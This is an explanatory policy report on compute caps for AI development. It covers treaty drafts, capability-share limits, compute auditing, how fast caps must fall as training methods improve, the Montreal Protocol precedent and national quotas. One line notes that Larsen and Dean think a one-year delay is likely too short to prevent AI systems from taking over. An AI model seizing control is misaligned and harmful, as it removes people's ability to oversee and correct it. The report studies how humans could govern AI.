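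Even the figure for the world's total AI compute is an estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip companies often don't disclose exact sales.

Production is probably the easiest quantity to monitor, since so few companies can make advanced chips. However, a production limit would not restrict chips already in use. If all 15 million H100-equivalents trained models for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 15 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, enough for about 1,900 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A production limit alone would therefore slow the growth of training for years before it reduced the amount.

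The "hardwired pause" proposal would change the kind of chip as well as the number of chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training needs certain operations that a chip for running finished models can restrict. Inspectors would then have to check a chip's design at the factory instead of its activity in a data centre, although older chips would still need monitoring.

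### What a limit on training leaves out

Compute thresholds date from a time when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that this approach might be reaching its limits. Leading companies had reportedly found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models were getting better results by working through problems at length before answering. Caputo warned that rules tied to pretraining scale could become less effective just as new sources of capability appeared. Developers still do large pretraining runs, and Anthropic plans to begin another in January 2027, but they now have several other ways to use compute.

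One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pretrained model's score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later disclosed that this stage, which produced the model R1-Zero, took 512 chips 198 hours. That is about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the 2.8 million used to train the original model. Mathematics suits this method because software can check the answers, so other abilities may improve less. A cap that counts every stage of training would include those chip-hours, but they would barely change the total.

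DeepSeek's experiment also shows the effect of computation at the time of use. When R1-Zero answered each question 64 times and gave the most common answer, its score rose from 71 to 86.7 per cent with no additional training compute.

Using a model can take as much computation as training it. By a standard approximation, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Using the finished model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 10¹¹ parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁶. Half a billion of the longer answers would use another 10²⁵ FLOP, which a cap on training would not count. A company could use that computation to give customers better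 answers, or to run thousands of copies of the model doing AI research.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on examples produced with R1, a successor to R1-Zero. The student scored 72.6 per cent on the same contest. Alibaba's model scored only 47 per cent when trained directly with reinforcement learning instead.

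Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, is hard to handle under a per-run cap. Starting the student's count from zero ignores the compute that produced the teacher, but including that compute means a small company could break the cap with a few days of computing by training a modest model on a frontier model's answers.

Trailing developers gain a lot from copying. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the leaders so closely. This advantage comes from distillation, but also from publications, stolen secrets and efficiency gains that others have already proven. A cap on the leaders would give the followers fewer new models to copy, but they could still catch up with the existing frontier using much less compute than the leaders needed.

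Regulators can close some of these gaps by counting more kinds of computation. A cap can cover reinforcement learning, including the attempts the model generates during training, and the computation used to produce artificial training data. It cannot easily cover every later use of the model without becoming a limit on AI services as a whole.

Counting only large training runs also leaves out experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a rule that only delays large training runs will build up a "software overhang" of better methods that companies have found but not yet used in a large run. Progress could then come in a burst once a regulator approved the next run, and rivals could steal the methods in the meantime.

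Some proposals make research compute the main target. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a hard cap on a company's total research compute with a progressive tax on compute below the cap. It also caps each training run as a backstop against evasion. The caps address dangers that could appear suddenly, while the tax addresses harms that grow more gradually as models become more capable.

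### Limiting the share spent on capabilities

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed two minimums that would leave little compute for capabilities. At least 70 per cent of a company's compute would have to serve outside customers. At least 25 per cent would have to go to safety research that the company publishes or be donated to outside safety organisations. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything the company does to improve its models, including training, experiments and AI systems that do research.

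This would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). These are shares of spending, not chip-hours, and the larger share includes some work that doesn't improve capabilities. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably sell much of the compute that a limit freed. The price it could charge for that much extra service is harder to predict.

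A company could get around the 70 per cent rule by letting a customer use its models to generate training data and then buying the data back. Lifland and colleagues would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with about as much access as employees would check that the outside service was genuine.

The safety minimum relies on publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and many projects are both. If a company must publish the results and most of the code, it pays the full cost of any capabilities work hidden in the safety budget and shares the benefit with its competitors. But it may also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. Under the proposal, the minimum would start at about 5 per cent,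 and companies could withhold some material with approval, such as code that reveals a model's design. Regulators would raise the minimum towards 25 per cent once the rules seemed to work.

If a government needed to act quickly, it could raise the customer minimum to 100 per cent. Companies would then have to leave chips idle when customers weren't using them, which would stop frontier training. They might generate training data in advance, though, and human engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

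Lifland and colleagues simulated the 70 and 25 per cent minimums starting from what they call Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. The team's median estimates for when this happens range from 2027 to 2030. The simulation assumes that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, so the effective allowance is 10 per cent. The rule slows progress in the simulation, but Lifland and colleagues object that most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. They would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems could help with safety research.

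For example, suppose that at full speed AI would take 12 months to pass through an early stage, four months for a middle stage and one month for the last and most dangerous stage. A rule that halves the speed throughout would double each of these times. It would add 17 months in total, but only one of them would fall in the most dangerous stage.

Lifland and colleagues also modelled a ban on using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. Compared with the compute minimums, the ban allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. A nine-month-old model is only slightly behind the latest one when progress is slow, but far behind when progress is fast. However, auditors would have to recognise which uses of a model count as AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer limits based on independent estimates of each company's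 risk, although these need competent assessors and are easier for a government to abuse.

Larsen and Dean expect their 15 per cent limit to cause a one-year delay, which they think is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

A constant percentage also becomes a looser limit as companies grow. Anthropic's spending on compute rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At that rate, its budget would grow about 13-fold in just under two years, and 5 per cent would then buy as much as 66 per cent does now. Even today, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have 50,000 for capabilities under a 5 per cent limit, enough for about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If the concern is one very large model, a share limit therefore needs to be combined with a per-run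 cap.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes identifying which automated AI research poses severe risks and setting thresholds for it. Only if a company crossed a threshold would incentives shift its compute and staff towards serving customers, new applications or safer research. Companies would keep more freedom until then, but the government would need reliable tests to detect when they had crossed a threshold.

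### Auditing a company's compute

A share limit depends on records that outsiders don't have today. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements that companies could publish, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to the underlying data. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs similar records, because a company could use compute that auditors don't monitor to break the limit. An auditor must check both that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute.

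In November 2026, Larsen and Dean described how such accounts could work. A company would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would give the chip type, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would also identify the code and data, and entries for models in use would record whether the outputs later fed into training.

The company would then convert all chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-hours. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The choice of conversion ratio affects the result, because chips differ in memory as well as arithmetic. Suppose a company spends 100,000 hours of a newer chip on customers and 100,000 hours of the H100 on capabilities research. If the newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, based on arithmetic speed, capabilities research takes 100,000 of 350,000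 H100-hours, or 29 per cent. If it counts as 1.7, based on memory speed, the share is 37 per cent. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion ratios.

AI systems and human reviewers would next sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute broadly, as any compute that helps improve capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes running experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training models, and using models internally for any of these. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely. The company would also estimate its idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks it hasn't yet switched on.

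Finally, the company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. The disclosure would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. These projects would be chosen at random, with the odds weighted by compute. Larsen and Dean want misreporting to carry legal liability, for example by making the figures part of a company's financial disclosures.

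They don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Once a limit hurts companies' finances and competitive position, companies have a strong reason to exploit any weakness in the accounts. Executives might deceive the auditor, or employees might hide work from the executives. Staff could also gradually start to classify doubtful jobs favourably without anyone deciding to lie. A company might also do some of its capabilities work on another company's chips.

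Larsen and Dean think auditors could, with additional measures, hold the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure to cheat. This is their own estimate, and no company has yet run such a system under a binding limit. If the figure means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities might be using 21 per cent. Under the stricter 5 per cent limit, a company that reported 5 per cent could be using 11 per cent, more than twice the limit.

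## Setting the cap and its rate of decline

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap on training compute looser every year. The idea of lowering the cap to compensate goes back at least to March 2023, when Time magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would then "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not give a starting figure or a rate of decline.

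### How fast the cap has to fall

Let g be the factor by which training methods improve in a year. If g = 3, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁵ this year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in methods since a base year, so under a fixed cap C it grows as

effective compute after t years = C × gᵗ

To hold effective compute at its starting level, the cap has to shrink by the same factor:

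cap after t years = C / gᵗ

For a cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule gives these figures:

| Yearly gain g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for the cap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 3 months |

After three years, the highest and lowest of these caps differ by a factor of about 150, so a mistake about g matters more than most arguments about the starting figure. If a government assumes g is 3 and it is actually 6, effective compute doubles every year and is eight times too high after three years. If g is actually 16, effective compute is about 150 times too high by then. If the government assumes 6 and g is actually 3, developers have an eighth of the intended effective compute after three years.

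A government that wants to slow progress without stopping it can let effective compute grow by a chosen factor h each year. The cap is then C × (h/g)ᵗ. With h = 2 and g = 3, the cap falls by a third each year and stands at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. Even a fixed cap slows progress. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and g = 3, a fixed cap reduces the growth of effective compute from 15-fold to threefold a year.

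### Estimates of how fast methods improve

Published estimates of g range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. At 60, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall below 5 × 10²⁰ in three years.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared the training compute of language models from the previous decade with how well those models predicted text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 for modern models but uses a more cautious 3 in its own forecast.

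A more direct method is to look for pairs of models in which the later one matches the earlier one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale, found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable and had few such pairs to work with.

Part of the disagreement is about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the same improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny run, all the innovations tested together gave a gain of about 7.9 times. At the scale of 2023's largest models, the estimated gain is 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine-tenths of that larger gain comes from switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models,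 and from better balancing model size and amount of data. Spread over ten years, the larger gain is about 2.2 times a year and the smaller about 1.2.

This matters because a falling cap pushes developers towards smaller runs. If methods help less at that size, a government that keeps dividing by the g of frontier models will tighten the cap more than it needs to. No proposed cap is anywhere near 10¹⁵ FLOP, though, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

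Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements shared across the industry from those that belong to one company. The shared improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. But the compute that different developers needed to reach the same capability varied by up to 61 times. The analysis covers a limited set of tests and leaves out reasoning models, which have improved a great deal since. Even so, a cap based on the industry average would be much too loose for the most efficient developer, whose methods a regulator is least likely to know.

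A regulator in 2026 has no agreed value of g to use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

### Whether a cap would also slow the methods

Researchers develop better methods by running experiments, which take compute. If a cap made those experiments impossible, g would fall and the cap could come down more slowly.

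The evidence suggests that only a very tight limit would slow algorithmic innovation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original research on each. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, in many cases because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, and about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s.

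If such a limit blocked half of all innovations, and each innovation contributed equally to progress, a yearly gain of a factor of 3 would shrink to √3, or about 1.7. A cap of 10²⁶ would then have to fall only to 1.9 × 10²⁵ in three years, instead of 3.7 × 10²⁴. But a per-run cap of 10²⁶ would barely restrict experiments of this size, so a government should not expect this slowdown in the early years.

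The compute used to develop new methods has grown about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continues, Barnett expects the median compute to reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level could then start to slow research. The study covers only published work on pretraining. It leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much compute researchers used. However, researchers who were short of compute would probably learn to use it more efficiently.

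*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that innovations that work without much compute gave gains of up to 3.5 times, but that the most important advances depend on compute. This finding and Barnett's can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if a method can be discovered with little compute but gives its full benefit only in a large run, as happened with the transformer. Researchers could then still discover such methods under a cap, but developers couldn't get the full benefit until the cap was raised.

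AI systems that do research could push g in the other direction. Tadepalli modelled a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. For this to happen, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough and do more research with each unit of compute. The acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent of those with the fastest. The compute in this model is inference compute, which a training cap does not limit. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether a cap would prevent the acceleration. But it is a good reason not to assume that g will stay at its past value.

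### The levels that have been proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and for ways to verify them. Four of the eight give figures for a ban on training. A fifth set of figures comes from a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. That treaty is easy to confuse with *A Narrow Path*, a later proposal by Miotti and co-authors that has much higher limits.

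| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence, regulation or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and co-authors) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti–Wasil treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
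| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. That gap equals a little over six years of progress in methods at g = 3, and two and a half years at g = 16. The threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, 10²⁵ operations, is between the two.

The figures are also less comparable than they look. Read literally, the Miotti–Wasil treaty would miss most of a modern training run, because it counts only operations on 32-bit numbers and developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. The MIRI draft counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The speed limits matter too, because a developer with one cluster held to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need nearly eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

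Some drafts set no ceiling. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty with a compute threshold for strict oversight. Above that threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if they judged its risks unacceptable.

### The MIRI draft in detail

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in all other countries.

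Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report it in advance and hand over its code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

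A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of finished models and is aimed mainly at existing ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. They see no practical way to stop people using these models, but think governments could prevent large modifications. The technical body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

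Within 120 days, each country would have to register every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site open to inspection. The limit would cover chips in one place as well as chips in different places that are connected closely enough to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years.

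The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change the compute limits and the 16-chip rule immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council, initially made up of the United States and China, would act only by consensus. Either country could veto any decision by the technical body.

The draft would ban the research that makes a yearly decline necessary, rather than schedule a decline, to try to bring g close to 1. Scher and colleagues argue that if methods went on improving threefold a year, the smallest clusters inspectors had to monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once.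 They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to limit the ban to work on more capable general models and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

### Whether these limits are too low

By late 2025, the largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the MIRI limit of 10²⁴, without causing a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need almost 2,000 years to match such a run. Critics therefore ask why anyone should ban models much smaller than those already in use. The European Union applies its strictest duties only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. A government that proposed a limit of 10²⁴ would have to justify banning models that other laws don't count as frontier AI.

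In reply, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* agrees that the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the sense at issue. But nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and the paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also assumes that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model. People could keep using existing models under the limit. The paper isn't committed to the exact figures, and it admits that 10²⁴ is a gamble, since that might already be enough to train a superintelligence.

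This is a reasonable argument for a margin of safety, but it doesn't establish how large the margin should be. The same uncertainty could justify a cap of 10²³ or 10²⁵. The choice depends on how likely someone thinks disaster is at each level, and on how much they value the models that a lower cap would rule out.

A more practical concern is that low caps are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more, because of their cooling equipment. A centre a tenth that size has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. In 13 weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below this in about a year at g = 3, and in five months at g = 16. A developer could then exceed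 the cap in a data centre that satellites might miss.

Below that level, governments would have to rely on knowing where every chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would still work under a lower cap, but finding hidden ones would not. Their figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. The MIRI paper concedes that its 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

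### How governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The best precedent for lowering a limit on a manufactured product is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty requires each country to cut its production and consumption by set percentages on set dates, measured against a baseline, the amount it produced and consumed in an earlier period. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by its effect on ozone, because some do more damage per tonne than others.

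The first version of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from 1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. As the science became more alarming and substitutes improved, governments tightened this schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries got until 2010 and help from a fund that richer countries paid into.

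The treaty makes this kind of revision fairly easy. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science and the available substitutes. The parties can then adjust the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers. They decide by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party after six months, without ratification by national parliaments. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that each country ratifies.

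The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. It reduces them without ending them:

| | Most developed countries | China and most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years used for the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
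| Later cuts from baseline | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final level | 85% below baseline in 2036 | 80% below baseline in 2045 | 85% below baseline in 2047 |

Each baseline also includes a share of the country's earlier allowance for HCFCs, an older group of chemicals. Most of the baseline years for developing countries came after the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to produce more while the baseline was being measured. A compute agreement that based its limits on future use would create the same incentive.

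The original treaty worked well. By 2023, countries had eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it bans, and a United Nations panel expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066. It is too early to judge Kigali, since most developing countries have only recently frozen their HFC consumption.

Compliance with the CFC phase-out was not perfect. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. They could detect the rise because CFCs mix into the air around the world, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

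A compute cap would also have to fall much faster. Developed countries have 17 years, from 2019 to 2036, to cut HFCs by 85 per cent. At g = 3, a compute cap would have to fall by 85 per cent in 21 months just to keep effective compute level. A tonne of CFC does the same damage every year, so every cut reduces the harm. A compute cap would have to fall by two-thirds each year to offset better methods, and only cuts beyond that would reduce effective compute.

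### A timetable, a formula or a review

With a fixed timetable, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, developers know years in advance how much compute they may use, and governments don't have to negotiate each reduction separately. But the timetable depends on a guess about g. If the guess is too low, models will keep getting more capable each year even if every developer obeys the cap. If it is too high, developers will no longer be able to train models as good as those they trained the year before. They would then ask for exemptions, or their governments would threaten to leave the agreement.

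A formula could adjust the cap as g changes, tying it to measured progress in methods much as oil depletion formulas tie each year's output to the reserves left in the ground. But this progress is hard to measure. If a regulator used the direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could fall in a year to 5 × 10²⁵ or to 2.5 × 10²³, depending on which pair of models the regulator chose. The errors would also compound if several estimates in a row were bad.

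A regulator could keep one year's error from carrying over to the next by measuring a level instead of a rate. Each year, a public laboratory would work out the least compute it needed to match a fixed reference model. If the reference model originally took 10²⁶ FLOP and the laboratory now needed 2 × 10²⁵, the new cap would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the laboratory would know only the methods that companies had shared with it, and companies would have a strong reason to keep their best ones secret, because revealing them would lower the cap. The cap would then seem to track progress closely while the best developer pulled ahead unnoticed. Access to training code, which the MIRI draft gives its technical body, would reduce this problem.

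Periodic review leaves the decision to people, who can consider evidence that no formula includes. The Institute for Law & AI argues that any compute threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. Under the Miotti–Wasil treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and a new international agency would eventually be able to adjust it. Between yearly meetings, effective compute under an unchanged cap would grow threefold at g = 3 and 16-fold at g = 16. If reviews followed the Montreal Protocol's four-year cycle of expert reports, it would grow 81-fold between reviews even at g = 3.

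A review fails when the parties can't agree and the old figure stays in force, which can happen without a dramatic dispute. The EU's threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP, as it was when the AI Act took effect in August 2024, although the Commission has the power to amend it. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, a run of that size now produces a model that would have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

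The voting rules determine who benefits from a deadlock. Suppose the Director-General in the MIRI draft made an emergency cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The limit would go back to 10²⁴ if either the United States or China withheld its approval for 30 days, so either country could restore the looser cap by doing nothing.

A better design would put a timetable in the agreement that the parties could slow down only by agreement but a smaller majority could speed up. The cap would keep falling if they deadlocked. It could start by falling threefold a year, near the low end of the estimates, with frequent reviews to check whether legally trained models were still improving. This combines the fixed steps and quick adjustments that worked for CFCs. It would still fail if the cap fell so far that a major country preferred to withdraw, so the parties would need a way to correct a rate that turned out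 too high.

### Raising or ending the cap

The drafts give much less detail on how a cap should end than on how it should begin. Yudkowsky's ceiling would last indefinitely. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when a new federal department has its staff and safety rules, even if no one has solved the technical problems. The Miotti–Wasil treaty would let its agency lift the limit once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

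Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Other conditions are broad agreement that alignment methods work for superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

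The first of these conditions may be impossible to meet convincingly. Scher and colleagues also argue that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in much more capable systems. If so, years of success with models below the cap would be weak evidence about models above it. Parties could raise the cap in small steps and test the new models after each step, but this would help only if the dangers grew gradually enough for the tests to detect them.

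Parties raising the cap again would also have to account for the methods discovered while it was falling. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP falls threefold a year for five years, to about 4 × 10²³, to offset equally fast progress in training methods. Restoring it to 10²⁶ would immediately allow 243 times the original effective compute, because developers would still have the better methods. They would probably also have far more chips ready to use. Raising the cap threefold would release one year of that progress.

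Countries can also leave a cap more easily than they can agree to end it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to consent to raising the limit. The Miotti–Wasil treaty lets any country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

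## Dividing the cap among countries

An aggregate cap must be divided into national quotas, and the parties would start from very unequal positions. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power and China slightly less than 10 per cent, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which reports estimates by Epoch AI. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so these recent additions make up nearly all existing AI computing power.

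### Splitting 100 units

The table divides a cap of 100 units among countries under each of the rules negotiators would be most likely to consider. Output figures are International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, and population figures are United Nations estimates for the same year.

| Rule | United States | China | Rest of the world | Who would refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI computing power | 72 | 10 | 18 | China, because the rule preserves a gap that US export controls helped to create |
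| GDP at market exchange rates | 26 | 17 | 57 | The United States, which would lose almost two-thirds of its present share |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 15 | 20 | 65 | The United States, which would also rank below China |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 | The United States, which would have less than India |
| Equal shares for the two main powers | 41 | 41 | 18 | The United States, which would give up its lead; others might resent having no part in the bargain |
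| Halfway from existing computing power to GDP at market rates | 49 | 13.5 | 37.5 | The United States, for its loss; China, because it would still have little more than a quarter of the American quota |

Economists call a division by existing use grandfathering. Every country gives up the same fraction of its existing capacity, which suits those that already have chips. China would object that the United States has restricted chip sales to it since 2022 and would now be turning those restrictions into a permanent ceiling. The quotas also depend on whether capacity is measured by number of chips or by computing power. China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but a smaller share of the computing power because many of its chips are slow.

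GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, is a rough guide to how much use an economy has for advanced AI. The United States ranks first when GDP is measured at market exchange rates, but China does when it is adjusted for price differences between countries, so each government would insist on the measure that favoured it. Dividing the cap by population gives everyone an equal claim, which makes some sense if a disaster would threaten everyone equally. But India would get about 18 units and the United States 4, so an American government seems unlikely to sign.

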